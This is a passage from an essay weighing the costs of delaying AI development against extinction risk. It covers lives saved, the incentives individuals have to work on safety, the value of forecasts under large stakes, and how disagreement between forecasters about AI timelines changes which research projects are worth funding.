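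Counting lives makes the comparison harder still. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, a year's delay means 30 million more deaths, or 0.36% of the world's population. Many of those people would be old, though. If each would have gained ten more years, while a typical victim of a catastrophe would lose forty, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by about 0.09 percentage points. If AI could also slow ageing, the delay would have to cut that risk by more.

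Someone who gives equal weight to every generation over the next million years should be far more willing to wait for AI. For her, a thousand-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by just over 0.1 percentage points, even though no one alive today would benefit from AI. Few people who want AI soon, for themselves or for a sick parent, would accept such a delay.

Agar never says how small he thinks the risk is, so it is hard to know whether he is right about delay. On the numbers used here, he is clearly right if the risk is one in ten thousand. But his argument is only a weak reason to avoid safety research that doesn't slow AI down. He himself favours reasonable steps to reduce the risk, and says it is good that some people worry about it.

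### Large stakes and the three premises

These stakes weaken the concern premise most. A 25-year-old engineer has a strong interest in avoiding a catastrophe that might kill her at 64, and in getting a treatment that might save her life at 70. She can see this without caring about anyone else, let alone people a million years from now.

Even if she has a reason to care, there may be nothing for her to do. Shulman and Thornley observe that although nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, working for one is in very few people's interest, because each person bears the burden of her own work but shares the benefit with everybody. On their cautious assumptions, the precautions cost about $1,200 per American and are worth about $2,000 to each, so she would do well to vote for them. But if she gave up her career to help, she would lose far more than $1,200 and make almost no difference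 to her own chance of survival.

Large stakes don't make anyone better at forecasting. If a forecaster's statements have no connection with what will happen, they are useless however large the possible loss is. A larger loss only lowers the probability at which it becomes sensible to act. In the research example, that threshold was 0.47%. With a loss ten times as large, it would be 0.047%, and a government could then act on a forecast that was only slightly informative. But it would still need some reason to think the risk was above 0.047%, and an uninformative forecast can't provide one.

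Large stakes also do not give officials anything useful to do. If nothing they can do would change the probability, *e* is zero, so the benefit is zero however large *B* is. Hanson's prince in 1500 could do nothing about nuclear weapons, and knowing how many people they could kill would not have helped him.

Very large stakes can even make a forecast less useful. If they lower the threshold so far that the officials would fund the research whatever any serious forecaster told them, the officials don't need a forecast to make that decision. This reasoning is close to Holly Elmore's position on pausing AI development, and it supports the action premise. A forecast could still help the officials decide which research to fund first.

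### When forecasters disagree by decades

Some forecasters still think transformative AI is more than a working lifetime away, but many no longer do. Suppose an official gives equal weight to two forecasters, one with a median of fifteen years and the other with a median of seventy. Each thinks that, if transformative AI has not yet arrived, the chance of it arriving in the next year is always the same. The official should then put the chance of it arriving at about 32% within fifteen years and 58% within forty. To say that it will come after today's workers have retired, she would have to be nearly certain that the first forecaster is wrong.

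Their disagreement has more effect on which projects she should choose. The table gives the present value, at a 3% discount rate, of being able to prevent a £100 loss when AI arrives, provided the work is ready in time.

| Time the work takes | Median of fifteen years | Median of seventy years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three years | £48 | £22 |
| Fifteen years | £19 | £14 |

A three-year project is worth more than twice as much if the first forecaster is right. A fifteen-year project is worth only about 40% more, because an early arrival makes the loss more urgent but also the work more likely to be late. If the longer project costs £10 and would succeed, she should pay for it whichever forecaster she believes. If it costs £16, she should pay if she expects AI within about fifteen years but not if she expects it in seventy.

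A defender of the objection can still say that dates decades away are too unreliable to plan around, and that for many jobs no date would change what anyone does this year. An accountant with no influence over AI may have no reason to act differently now even if transformative AI arrives in 2030, because she can't do anything useful about it. When she retires has little to do with that.
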